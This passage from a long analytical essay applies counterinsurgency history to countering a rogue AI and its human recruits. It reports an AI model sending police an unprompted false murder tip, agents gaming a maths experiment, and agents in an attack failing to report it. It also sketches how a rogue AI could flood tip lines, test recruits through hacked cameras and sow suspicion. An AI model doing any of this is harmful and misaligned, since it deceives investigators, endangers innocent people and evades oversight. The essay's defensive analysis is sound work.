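These numbers are small, but the median was only 24 useful tips per province per week, and a single tip could lead soldiers to a bomb factory. The difference between the two effects makes sense, because someone angry with the government can punish it safely by saying nothing, while someone angry with the insurgents has to take the risk of giving a tip. Insurgents at improvised checkpoints could search a person's phone for calls to the hotline. In a Baghdad survey, people who had witnessed a crime but not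 reported it most often gave fear of revenge as the reason.

If people behaved similarly in a conflict with an AI, the police could lose more tips by raiding the wrong family than they gained by offering a reward, though nobody has compared the two effects.

### A hotline full of false calls

The tip lines in Iraq were constantly attacked with false calls. *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence* (Shaver, 2016) uses daily records from a hotline that British forces ran in Basra. Between June 2006 and February 2007, the hotline received an average of about four credible tips a day, roughly 1% of all calls. On its worst day, 10 October 2006, it received 2,122 false calls and nine tips.

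The national hotline in Baghdad received about 5,000 calls a day, and its operators could answer only about one in five. Three out of four calls were harassment or death threats. Some operators slept on the floor under their desks because travelling home was so risky. When officials first proposed a hotline, none of the Iraqi officers they asked agreed to answer calls, because they feared somebody would recognise their voices.

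The Basra line still seems to have helped. When tips increased, British forces found more roadside bombs and weapons caches over the next two weeks, and bomb and mortar attacks fell about a week later. Shaver found no sign that false tips had drawn soldiers into ambushes. But total attacks did not clearly fall. The statistical model also has more than 80 terms for only 310 days of data, so a different model could easily give different results.

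An operator can usually recognise a death threat within seconds, but a well-written false tip takes much longer to check, and a rogue AI could write thousands of them with almost no effort.

### What cash rewards have bought

None of these studies measured the effect of paying people. According to Shaver and Shapiro, officials running Iraq's national hotline publicised it separately from the American cash rewards programme because they worried that patriotic callers might not want to look like paid informers. One of the officials' documents called the rewards programme "not necessarily appealing to good Samaritans". The officials were making a judgement about how to advertise the hotline, and there seems to be no test of it from Iraq.

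The best-known programme is Rewards for Justice, which the US State Department has run since 1984. The department says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. One early success came from a recruit of Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Yousef tried to use the recruit, a student named Istaique Parker, to get bombs onto airliners. Parker contacted American officials instead, and Pakistani and American agents arrested Yousef in Islamabad in 1995. In 2003 an informant received $30 million for the location of Saddam Hussein's two sons.

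These cases show that large rewards sometimes accompany very valuable information, but they don't show that the money produced it. Parker was frightened as well as tempted, and might have come forward for protection alone. The department does not publish how many false tips it receives or how many hours it spends checking them. The programme offered $25 million for information about Osama bin Laden but got no decisive tip, and American intelligence eventually found him by tracing his courier. No public study appears to compare similar fugitives with and without a reward.

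### Paying corporate whistleblowers

Research on company fraud gives a better comparison. Under the US False Claims Act, an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where rewards are available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The study found no increase in frivolous suits. However, health care also differs from other industries in other ways, and the data exclude undiscovered frauds.

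In 82% of the cases with a named employee in the same study, that person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed. This is a reason for large payments, which can partly compensate for a ruined career, though they do less for somebody who fears violence.

Laboratory evidence makes the worry about civic motives look less serious. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that money made people more likely to report wrongdoing and did not substantially weaken their desire for social approval. The participants were playing a game, so the result may not apply to a worker whose neighbours despise informers.

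False reports are a greater concern. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020) tested legal protection for whistleblowers in another experiment. When protection was easy to obtain, people made more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, and the participants acting as prosecutors became less willing to investigate. Protection can therefore attract false reports even without a cash reward. Requiring facts to support a claim reduced the problem.

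The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of them, more than everyone else combined.

### A false murder tip from Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip without anyone asking it to. Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. One page was from a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. UA.News'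 *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* reports that Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

The tip went to spam and never reached a detective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in October, a delay the police called unacceptable. The police also told PhillyVoice that a person vets every tip before anyone follows it up (*Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case*, 2026).

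The case is good evidence that a machine can pollute a tip line with false tips, since a small and fairly cheap model wrote a plausible witness statement while doing something else. It doesn't show that the tip harmed an investigation or that the filter is good at recognising false tips. The Pulse of NH reports that officials did not explain why this one went to spam, and a tip from a nervous witness who left the same fields blank might have gone there too.

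### How many false tips it would take

Suppose that five investigators can each check eight tips a day, for a total of 40. They receive four true tips a day, about as many as the Basra hotline, and can't tell which ones are true until they check them. If they choose tips at random, the number of true ones they check each day is

4 × 40 / (4 + F)

where F is the number of false tips, as long as the total is at least 40.

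With 36 false tips a day, the team can check every tip. With 396, it reaches a true tip every two and a half days, and with 1,116, it reaches one a week. At that rate, the team is close to useless if a tip about a device is useful for only a few days. With 3,996 false tips a day, which would cost the AI about $40 at a cent each, the team reaches a true tip every 25 days. Hiring five more investigators would only shorten that wait to twelve and a half days.

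The table uses invented figures to show what different rules could achieve against an AI that would otherwise send 3,996 false tips a day. The filter removes 99% of false tips and 10% of true ones. If informants must verify their identity, the AI can obtain only 36 stolen identities a day, but half of the honest informants stay away. If they must leave a $50 refundable deposit, the AI is willing to commit $4,800 a day, and a quarter of honest informants stay away.

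| Rule | False tips a day | True tips a day | True tips checked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open form | 3,996 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Automatic filter | 40 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Verified identity | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| $50 deposit | 96 | 3 | 1.2 |

The filter does best here, but it would also be the easiest for the AI to learn to beat. If it caught only half of the false tips, the team would be back to one true tip every two weeks.

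Requiring informants to verify their identity does well even though it loses half of the true tips. Its main drawback is that it deters people who are afraid to give their name, and they may know the most. The SEC partly solves this by letting informants stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip and confirms who they are. The lawyer's fee could come out of the reward. Someone could still use a stolen identity, leaving a stranger's name attached to a false accusation of murder.

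The police can keep a deposit only after checking a tip and finding that somebody made it up. If the deposit were $50, and they checked 1% of tips and returned the other deposits without reading the tips, a false tip would cost the AI an average of 50 cents. To prevent this, they would have to hold each deposit until they had checked the tip, which would also tie up honest people's money. Some could not spare the money, and the payment might reveal them to an AI that was watching their bank account.

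A reward makes false tips more attractive to people who simply want money. If each false tip has a chance s of earning a reward R, and otherwise loses a deposit D, lying pays when

sR > (1 − s)D

With a $50 deposit, lying to the police for a $10,000 reward pays if it works more than about once in 200 tries. For a $1,000 reward, it has to work more than about once in 21 tries. Large rewards therefore need much more careful checking, and the police should pay only for things they can confirm, such as a device in a socket.

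This does little to prevent malicious denunciation. Someone who wants a neighbour arrested may happily lose $50, and a rogue AI that wants to discredit an honest engineer isn't doing it for the reward. Better protections are to treat an accusation as a reason to look for other evidence, and to prosecute people who knowingly lie. An AI can't go to prison, but if the police gave priority to tips delivered in person, it would have to hire someone to lie to an officer, who could then ask that person where the story came from.

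### Who would have something to report

The people and organisations likely to notice an AI's recruits would need different kinds of encouragement:

| Informant | What they might notice | What might get them to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Boxes of parts arriving at the technician's flat | An easy way to report, with little or no payment |
| Errand platforms | One client placing many strange jobs | A legal duty and a known contact in the police |
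| Banks | One account paying several strangers | Existing duties to report suspicious transactions |
| Fellow workers | An unfamiliar box, or a colleague in the wrong room | Protection at work and perhaps a reward |
| Recruits | The AI's messages, payments and instructions | Immunity and protection first, then possibly a reward |

Paying the public for information may matter less than it did in Iraq, because a law can require banks and platforms to search their records for patterns that no individual could see. The companies would still have to limit how much they reported, because reporting every odd errand would overwhelm the police with true but useless information.

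Paying for information is most promising with the supervisor and with recruits who have not yet done the job. An unwitting courier who refuses a $30 errand loses $30. A platform could remove that loss by paying the fee to anyone who reports a suspicious job before starting it, but it would need to check that people were not posting jobs for their friends to report.

A larger reward could expose the person who receives it. If $10,000 appeared in the supervisor's account, an AI with access to the bank's records could guess who had talked. Cash or delayed payment would be safer. The supervisor should also be able to refuse the money without losing protection.

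### Hotlines for AI agents

Other AI systems might notice a rogue AI before any person does. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) describes two new hotlines that let AI agents report each other. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents that can read web pages but not send messages. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* explains that such an agent can write its report into the address of a page it requests. The second, the AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access and also accepts reports from people. Agents had made three calls by mid-September, two of them about the Hugging Face attack, according to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*.

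Some evidence suggests that AI agents will report misconduct. Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 difficult mathematical problems. One agent found a way to submit answers without solving anything, and others copied it. About a quarter of the agents then opposed the cheating. Cadena 3 reports that they checked the false proofs, warned the others and used a tool meant for reporting software faults to complain to the human organisers. They eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14.

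The agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved differently. Only five or six considered reporting it, and none did. The experiment's agents had been told to follow the rules or risk losing their reward, which may explain part of the difference. A hotline alone would not have been enough if the agents had no inclination to use it.

The hotlines have the same weakness as the Philadelphia form, since a rogue AI could send them thousands of invented reports. A developer could check a report against its own logs to confirm that the agent existed and had seen what it described, whereas asking for a passport would not help. Blocking every message from a machine would also block honest warnings. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails that he found "vaguely coherent". At least one came from an agent that identified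 itself as an AI.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects that training agents to inform on each other could lead to automated surveillance, in which people fear that an AI will call the police over something they said. A narrow rule would reduce that danger. Agents could report unauthorised computer access or attempts to recruit people for it, but not users' opinions.

### Bounties for capturing an AI

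A government could also pay people to bring in the AI itself. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers AI systems that keep running after nobody can tell who owns them. If such a system is running on a cloud provider's servers, Fagan would generally give ownership to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. If capturing an AI costs more than the AI is worth, a government or charity could add a prize. Fagan writes mostly about untaxed businesses, but also proposes bounties for capturing autonomous AI that harms society.

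A bounty for a dangerous system, such as a rogue AI, should require the winner to hand it over. Ownership is a sensible reward for capturing an abandoned newsletter program, but a bad one for capturing a rogue AI, which might persuade its new owner to switch it back on.

It would also be hard to decide what counts as a capture. A copy on one disk may be worth very little if ten thousand others are still running, and an AI can easily make another. When the French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid for rat tails in 1902, people cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the money, according to the historian Michael Vann. A fixed price per copy might similarly encourage people to let the AI copy itself onto their computers.

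A better bounty would pay for information that lets engineers find unknown copies of the AI or shut down a server it depends on. It should not allow amateurs to break into other people's systems, since a careless bounty hunter could damage a hospital's network or alert the AI before engineers are ready. The technician who kept a copy on a disconnected disk would be an obvious claimant, if they also had immunity for hiding the disk.

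### Laws for AI whistleblowers

Existing laws on AI whistleblowers protect people who report but do not generally pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a model copying itself may not be covered. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

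The European Union's protection is broader. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Neither the directive nor the AI Act offers a reward. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that proposed national protection for people who report AI security weaknesses and violations.

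Older laws sometimes allow payments to an AI company's employees for information. For example, if the company had lied to investors about a model's safety, the SEC could reward whoever exposed the lie. But the money would come out of a penalty on the company, often years later, and if a rogue AI belonged to nobody, there would be nobody to penalize. Lawmakers who wanted quick reports about such an AI would need a separate fund.

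They would also have to reach people outside AI companies. The supervisor at the water company has never worked for one, and may not realise that the box has anything to do with AI. To report it, the supervisor only needs to be confident that they won't lose their job if it turns out to be an ordinary router.

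## Making the AI and its recruits distrust each other

If the supervisor reports the unfamiliar box and the police quietly remove it, the AI will lose contact with the device. It may not be able to tell whether the device broke, a guard found it or the cleaner talked. The police could leave the AI guessing or hint that the cleaner had betrayed it.

Hinting that a recruit has changed sides would be an example of induced distrust, a method that weakens a group by making its leaders or members suspect betrayal. Unlike a defection programme, it can work even if nobody has changed sides, as long as the AI or its recruits believe somebody has. The AI can therefore lose a recruit who is still loyal. The method gives the police no evidence unless the suspected recruit becomes frightened and goes to them.

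### How suspicion does damage

A leader who suspects a member can keep them and risk betrayal, or get rid of them and perhaps lose a loyal helper. Suppose a loyal member is worth V to the group, a traitor would cost it D, and p is the chance that the suspect is a traitor. Getting rid of the suspect is the better choice when

pD > (1 − p)V

which is the same as p > V / (V + D). If a traitor would do nine times as much damage as a loyal member does good, the leader should act on any suspicion above 10%, although nearly nine in ten people under that much suspicion are innocent. An enemy who can make many loyal members look slightly suspicious can therefore do a lot of harm without having a single agent in the group. A leader who refuses to act on weak suspicion avoids this, but makes life easier for real infiltrators.

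Torture makes the problem grow, because people in pain give names to make it stop. If each prisoner names two new people and the leader arrests them all, one arrest grows to a total of 127 after six more rounds. If only half the prisoners each gave one new name, each original arrest would lead to one more on average.

### La bleuite

The best-known case comes from Algeria's war of independence against France (1954–1962). The National Liberation Front (FLN) led the rebellion and divided the country into military districts called wilayas. In 1957, Colonel Amirouche took command of Wilaya III, which covered Kabylie, a mountainous region east of Algiers.

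That year, a French captain, Paul-Alain Léger, was running a network of captured FLN members in Algiers. According to Cline (2005), in *Pseudo Operations and Counterinsurgency*, he had forced them to change sides by torturing them or threatening their families. Disguised as street sweepers and other city workers, they mixed with their old comrades, planted forged documents and spread rumours of treachery. Their blue overalls gave the affair its name, *la bleuite*, roughly "the blue disease".

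A master's thesis by Azzoug and Djouder (2021), *Les grandes opérations militaires et de renseignement dans la wilaya III*, describes how the fear of traitors reached the mountains. Léger arrested a young woman called Roza and told her there were traitors in the FLN. As proof, he showed her a letter with the rebel army's stamp, apparently from an official at Bordj Menaïel in Kabylie. He knew she could recognise local commanders' stamps and signatures, and he released her after she had seen the letter.

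Roza joined the rebels in Kabylie, where Captain Ahcène Mahiouz suspected her, partly because someone had seen her walking with Léger. Under interrogation, she named an intelligence lieutenant as her contact. Léger sent a real agent to find out what had happened to her, and the rebels tortured him until he confessed too. Mahiouz, nicknamed "Hacène the Torture", then extracted confessions and denunciations that led to killings and more arrests.

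On 3 August 1958, Amirouche warned the other commanders that he had discovered a vast French plot. He believed the traitors were mainly educated people, such as students, doctors and teachers. Wilaya III stopped recruiting, arrested young people arriving from Algiers and monitored private letters. The purge spread to neighbouring Wilaya IV, where about 500 people died.

Amirouche's secretary brought some of the first news of the killings when he fled to French officers at Tizi-Ouzou. "Protect me from the killers," he told them, according to The Press' *Massacre in Algeria* (1958). "I am suspect." French troops then searched the Akfadou forest and found hundreds of bodies.

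Estimates of the deaths in Wilaya III vary widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Bodies found by September 1958 | More than 400 |
| Papers found on Amirouche's body in 1959 | Up to 488 |
| Amirouche's secretary, for June to September 1958 | More than 700 |
| Azzoug and Djouder | About 1,800 |
| French officers | 3,000 to 4,000 |

The papers recorded 542 people tried, of whom 54 went free and 152 received death sentences. Most of the other 336 died under torture. The list would leave out anyone the rebels killed without a trial, so the true number of deaths is probably higher. But the French officers had a reason to exaggerate their success.

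### What historians dispute

It is unclear how much of this Léger caused. Krause (2019), in *‘A War to the Death’*, a review of a memoir by the former FLN fighter Rémy Mauduit, credits French intelligence with starting and feeding the purge by exploiting the paranoia of some FLN leaders. Ageron (1998), in *Complots et purges dans l'armée de libération algérienne (1958-1961)*, blames spy mania, fear of betrayal and sectarianism within the rebel army. Both could be right, since forged letters do little harm in a group whose members trust each other. Azzoug and Djouder also describe pressure on intellectuals in Wilaya III before Roza arrived.

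Amirouche's character is also disputed. In *Amirouche, une vie, deux morts, un testament*, the Algerian politician Sadi (2011) argues that the country's rulers after independence deliberately portrayed him as a bloodthirsty paranoiac who hated intellectuals. Sadi points out that Amirouche had set up a centre in Tunis for Algerian students in 1957. If Sadi is right, the case is more worrying, because a leader who valued educated people could still come to see them as spies.

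The effect on the war is harder to establish than the effect on Wilaya III. Ageron concludes that the purges often decimated the officers and demoralised the men. But *1958 A new Republic at war*, a French government history published by Chemins de mémoire, also attributes that year's military successes to border barriers that cut the rebels off from reinforcements. A new commander, Abderrahmane Mira, stopped the purge in mid-1959 because he had decided there was no plot. The FLN won independence three years later. Soufi (2004), reviewing *Meynier Gilbert, Histoire intérieure du FLN, 1954-1962*, wonders how the FLN won after so many killings and denunciations, and asks how far historians can trust the French intelligence files that record them.

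The purge produced some real defectors. In 1960, Mauduit's comrades tortured him because French intelligence had tricked them into suspecting him. He escaped to a French unit and volunteered to help hunt his torturers. Kalyvas's argument about burned villages applies here too, because FLN members had less reason to stay loyal once loyalty no longer protected them from their own side.

### Kenya's pseudo-gangs

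British forces in Kenya used turned insurgents differently in their war against the Mau Mau, an anti-colonial movement, between 1952 and 1960. The army officer Frank Kitson put captured Mau Mau into "pseudo-gangs", teams that dressed and behaved like insurgents so that they could meet real ones. According to Cline, these teams had about 200 members within roughly a year. New members started in chains on the plainest food, then gradually gained the right to carry weapons and go out alone. Kitson said the whole process occasionally took as little as 24 hours.

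The teams' main purpose was to find insurgents, whom they usually tried to capture alive. They avoided calling in troops straight after visiting a gang, since the Mau Mau would soon have worked out the connection. By 1954, Kitson believed his teams had accounted for more insurgents and weapons than any large military operation in the previous six months. Kitson was judging his own work, but Cline also thinks the teams had a definite impact.

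The British in Kenya also used a check that Mahiouz's interrogations lacked. Suspects walked past a row of ten or more hooded informers, who were not allowed to talk to one another. The British treated an identification as reliable only if three or four informers picked out the same person and gave matching details. This prevented one frightened person from starting a chain of arrests, though informers could still share a prejudice or a grudge.

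Pseudo-gang members posing as Mau Mau leaders sometimes ordered beatings, and Business Daily's *How the British government used reformists to capture Mau Mau* notes that abuses could easily go unchecked. The method depended on poor communication among the Mau Mau, who operated mostly in small groups and could rarely check whether visitors were genuine.

### Would an AI turn on its recruits?

An AI that felt no fear would still act on suspicion if it preferred plans that are less likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traitor would do the AI 20 units of harm and a loyal courier would bring it 1 unit of benefit. The AI would then do better to drop the courier once the chance of betrayal passed about 5%. For a cleaner with a night pass, whose loyalty would be worth 20 units, the threshold would be 50%. Hints of betrayal would therefore most readily make the AI drop the recruits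 it could most easily replace, and the incumbent would gain least from the AI losing those recruits.

The AI could also test its recruits by giving each one a different false address, then watching through hacked cameras to see where the police turned up. Investigators could protect a cooperating recruit by not reacting to every lead, as Kitson's teams did. But they would have to let some real deliveries go ahead, which could be dangerous.

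A purge like Amirouche's would probably not spread far among recruits who cannot name one another. The AI might also know about la bleuite from its training data and suspect that an incriminating letter had been planted. That suspicion would protect loyal recruits from false accusations, but it would also protect informants if it led the AI to dismiss real signs of betrayal.

There is little evidence about how suspicious a real AI would be. The agent that obeyed a "GO" message during the Hugging Face attack was, if anything, too trusting. But it was dealing with another machine, and a rogue AI that had survived for months might be far more careful.

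The AI's response to a recruit it suspected would matter more than the suspicion itself. If the AI stopped writing to the cleaner, the cleaner would lose the pay and have less reason to refuse an amnesty. But the AI might take revenge instead, and police who had encouraged its suspicion could not be sure which it would do.

### Showing recruits the truth

The police could also try to make recruits distrust the AI, and they may not need to lie to do it. Suppose the technician and the cleaner each received a message on the same evening saying "you're the only person I can trust with this". If detectives recovered the technician's copy, they could show it to the cleaner, who could compare it with the message on their own phone. That would be much more convincing than a public warning from a minister that rogue AIs lie.

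Other facts could damage recruits' trust in the AI just as much. The AI may have stopped answering a courier on the day the courier was arrested, or promised somebody a lawyer who never came. A recruit working for money would want to know whether the AI had failed to pay people, and a coerced recruit would want to know whether it had kept threatening people after they obeyed.

Nobody seems to have tested such disclosures on people working for an AI. In the cartel experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, players almost never formed a new cartel with a partner who had secretly reported them, so proof of betrayal can end cooperation between people. Kony's ban on radios suggests that he feared what his fighters might hear. People attached to an AI may react differently. They might decide that it had abandoned the courier to protect everyone else, or that it had lied to the technician but not to them.

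Police disclosures about the AI would have to be fair for recruits to believe them. If the AI usually paid on time, recruits would know, and an official who said it never paid would lose their trust. The police should therefore publish whole conversations where they can, including the parts that make the AI look generous.

Publishing even genuine messages could get somebody hurt, because the AI would know whose phone they came from. The police should wait until that person is safe and has agreed. In his book on Kenya, Kitson changed the names of Africans who had cooperated and obscured their faces in some photographs. Blacking out names in the AI's messages would be better than changing them, because a recruit who spotted a false detail might dismiss the whole conversation as a forgery.

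### The case against deception

The main moral objection to la bleuite is that it worked by getting innocent people killed. The more of them the FLN tortured, the better it worked, so their deaths were part of the method. Through the purge, the French got the FLN to carry out indiscriminate punishment for them.

The FLN's commanders were responsible for choosing to torture and kill, but somebody who deliberately sets off another person's cruelty shares the blame for the result. Many of those who died were students and other educated people who had joined the rebellion in good faith, although French soldiers could lawfully have shot many of the victims in battle. The claim that weakening Wilaya III saved lives elsewhere would be a serious argument for the operation if there were good evidence that the purge had shortened the war.

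The objection is even stronger for an AI's recruits. Most would be civilians whom the police have a duty to protect, and some would be working under threat. If detectives forged a message to make the AI think the cleaner had talked, they would risk the cleaner's life without consent. An undercover officer who answers one of the AI's job advertisements also deceives it, but takes the risk personally and makes nobody else look like a traitor. Police could reasonably use that kind of deception, under a judge's supervision, and refuse to frame real recruits.

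Lying also has a practical drawback, because recruits who catch officials in one lie may stop believing offers of pardon. In the earlier example, the cleaner who saw a 30% chance of capture would stay with the AI if their trust in the pardon fell from 90% to below 80%, and a single exposed forgery might lower it that far.

Deception can also become less effective as the enemy learns about it. In the Philippines, a government team spent three months posing as Huk guerrillas on the island of Panay, then invited the local commanders to a barbecue and killed or captured nearly all of them. But the Huks learned about such teams, and Cline reports that a later unit normally gave up trying to meet guerrilla groups. In Malaya, the British wanted to publicise how well they treated people who surrendered, but had to hide those who had agreed to return to the jungle as fake guerrillas. A government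 that offers an AI's recruits a safe way out would face the same conflict if it secretly sent some of them back undercover.

### When the AI spreads the suspicion

An AI could use all of this against the incumbent. In 1956 the French armed about 1,000 Algerians to fight the FLN as a secret guerrilla group called Force K, but most either belonged to the FLN already or soon joined it. According to Cline, the bodies they displayed as proof of their success were those of the FLN's opponents, and about 600 of the men escaped with their weapons. After a real betrayal like that, the incumbent would be much more likely to believe a forged message accusing an honest engineer.

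The water company could easily make Amirouche's mistake. Its most skilled engineers would attract the most suspicion because they could do the most damage as traitors, even though the company would need them most in an attack. It could suspend a suspect's access for a few days while somebody looked for evidence that did not come from the AI or from another suspect. It should keep paying the engineer, since an innocent person who has just lost their job is easier to recruit.

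## How the methods worked together in whole campaigns

An incumbent would rarely use one method at a time. In the week after finding the device at the water company, the police might threaten the cleaner with prison, promise protection to anyone who came forward, and pay the supervisor for a tip. Some methods could strengthen one another, while others could weaken each other. For example, offers of pardons would work less well if a forged message made recruits stop believing them.

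The earlier formula for leaving, g + (d + q − 1)P − rH > w, shows how two methods may succeed only when used together. The table gives the value of the left side for different chances of capture (d) and levels of expected harm from retaliation (rH). As in the earlier example, g and w are both 2, the penalty (P) is 10 and the pardon is 90% reliable (q), so the recruit leaves only if the value is above 2.

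| | Weak protection (rH = 3) | Good protection (rH = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of capture | −1.5, stays | 0.5, stays |
| 30% chance of capture | 1, stays | 3, leaves |

Better policing and better protection work here only when combined. Somebody who tested each one separately would conclude that both were useless. But if protection was already good when the police improved, the police would seem to deserve all the credit.

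### What 71 insurgencies suggest

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013), by Christopher Paul and three colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on whole campaigns. They wrote a history of each of the 71 insurgencies that began and ended between the Second World War and 2010, and recorded data on nearly 300 factors. They then set aside 11 wars because they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had largely decided the outcome, and one more because it had no clear result. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59 and lost 31.

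The researchers used these 59 wars to test 24 ideas about counterinsurgency. One, which they called "crush them", was to combine escalating repression with collective punishment. Of the 33 governments that tried it, 23 lost, whereas 18 of the 26 that did not try it won. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012), an earlier analysis of 30 of the wars, found that governments using repression often won a phase of a war but usually not the war itself. That could explain why attacks fell for 90 days after Russian shelling, as Lyall found, even though repression has a poor record overall.

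In a related comparison, governments that concentrated almost entirely on eliminating insurgents won 32% of the time, while those that gave at least equal attention to the reasons for the rebellion won 73% of the time. These percentages are best read as approximate, because they imply about 25 victories and the study's main table contains 28.

The strongest results concern what RAND calls tangible support: recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and places to hide. Every winning government substantially reduced it, and only two governments that did so lost. Popular support mattered less. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the insurgents' tangible support but the insurgents remained popular. They lost all three wars in which most people backed the government but the insurgents kept their tangible support. For a rogue AI, tangible support would include couriers, rented servers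 and stolen money. An AI with enough of these could be dangerous even if almost everybody hated it.

The study scored amnesty and rewards as a single idea, which received only "minimal support", meaning that governments that used them were not much more likely to win. A 2006 review, cited in RAND's guide to its own research, valued such programmes for taking enemy fighters off the battlefield, with South Vietnam's Open Arms programme as the model. Both findings can be right, though they seem to conflict. Open Arms recorded a huge number of defectors, and South Vietnam still lost the war. Losing governments also offer amnesties, sometimes because they are losing, so a comparison of winners and losers could miss a real benefit.

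### Why so few wars prove little

Five methods that a government either uses or doesn't use can be combined in 32 ways. The 59 wars therefore average fewer than two per combination, even before allowing for differences in terrain, foreign help or the strength of the insurgents. The study also found that effective practices "run in packs", meaning that winning governments did many things well at once. This is a good reason to try several methods, but it makes it very hard to tell which of them helped.

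Testing many factors can also turn up patterns by chance. If 300 factors had nothing to do with victory, about 15 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Paul and colleagues often got an idea from the history of one war and then tested it on the whole set, including the war it came from.

Some good practices may also be a result of winning rather than a cause. The study scores each government on 15 good practices and 11 bad ones, subtracting the bad from the good. Every government with a positive score won, and every government with a negative score lost. But the good practices include expanding secure areas and having the support of most local people, both of which are much easier for a government that is already winning.

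Scoring a war before it ends is a fairer test of the method. RAND's *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* did this for Afghanistan in early 2013, asking experts for worst-case assessments. It placed Afghanistan among the past wars that counterinsurgents had won, tied with the lowest-scoring of them, but the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Large foreign forces were still fighting when the war was scored, and their departure changed the conditions, so one bad forecast doesn't refute the method. But it suggests that a perfect record on past wars is weak evidence that a method can predict the next one.

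### Malaya: rewards after resettlement

Admirers of counterinsurgency cite the Malayan Emergency more often than any other campaign. From 1948 to 1960, British and Malayan forces fought communist guerrillas who came mainly from the country's Chinese minority. The government had denied many Chinese full citizenship, and rural squatters could not own the land they farmed.

The government began badly. Large army units swept through the jungle and seldom found anyone. Troops burned villages and moved the inhabitants, and new regulations allowed collective punishment and deportation. RAND scores these first two years in the guerrillas' favour. But the guerrillas were also making enemies. By October 1948 they had killed 223 civilians, most of them Chinese people who had been reluctant to support the revolution.

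In 1950 a new director of operations, Lieutenant General Harold Briggs, brought police, army and civil intelligence together and began moving about 500,000 squatters into guarded "New Villages". The guerrillas had depended on the squatters, willing or not, for food and information. According to BiblioAsia's *Civilians in the Crossfire*, people who worked outside the villages had to queue for searches and could take out only a bottle of water, because even tea might reach the enemy. Some food still reached the guerrillas despite these controls.

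The better-known rewards came after most of this resettlement. Sir Gerald Templer, who took charge in February 1952, offered large sums for accurate information and gave the police intelligence service, Special Branch, more independence and its own training school. Communists could also earn money by surrendering, handing in weapons or turning on their comrades, according to HistoryNet. Surrendered guerrillas gave Special Branch much of its intelligence. At the same time, Templer brought local elections and travelling clinics to the New Villages, extended citizenship to many more Chinese, and made clear that independence would follow the end of the fighting.

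One surrender could lead to many more. In 1958, after independence, a senior communist named Hor Lung gave himself up in the southern state of Johore. The authorities kept this secret while he went back into the jungle and persuaded about 160 others to surrender. He could do so because they knew him and were used to following his orders, whereas a courier who defected from a rogue AI would have no such following.

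No one can say how much the rewards achieved. A guerrilla might have surrendered because he was hungry, because he wanted the money, or because Britain was leaving anyway. By 1954 the guerrillas, who had numbered fewer than 8,000 at the start of the decade, also faced about 100,000 soldiers, police and special constables, plus 250,000 armed members of a part-time Home Guard. Rewards aren't the main element in any of the four common explanations RAND lists for the victory: control of the population, the campaign for "hearts and minds", Templer's personality, and the British army's ability to learn.

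The order of events probably mattered. Hunger and isolation gave guerrillas a reason to leave, and rewards and decent treatment then gave them a viable alternative. But an incumbent could not justify copying the resettlement. The nearest equivalent against a rogue AI would be to cut whole towns off the internet so that the AI could not reach anyone in them, which would punish many people it had never contacted. Across all the wars in the study, the evidence gave only minimal support for resettlement, so even the practical case for it depends heavily on Malaya.

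### Iraq: four failures before the Awakening

In the Anbar Awakening, which began in the autumn of 2006, Sunni tribes in Anbar, a province west of Baghdad, turned against al-Qaida in Iraq (AQI), an armed group many of their members had fought alongside. The Americans later paid tribesmen and former insurgents $300 a month each to guard their own areas, as the Sons of Iraq. By the end of 2007 there were about 100,000 of these guards, whose pay at that rate would have totaled $30 million a month.

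Iraqi tribes had tried to change sides before. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, in *Testing the Surge* (2012), describe four attempts:

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Albu Nimr tribe, 2004 | The Americans assigned about a dozen special forces soldiers to work with it. AQI killed many tribesmen and the alliance collapsed. |
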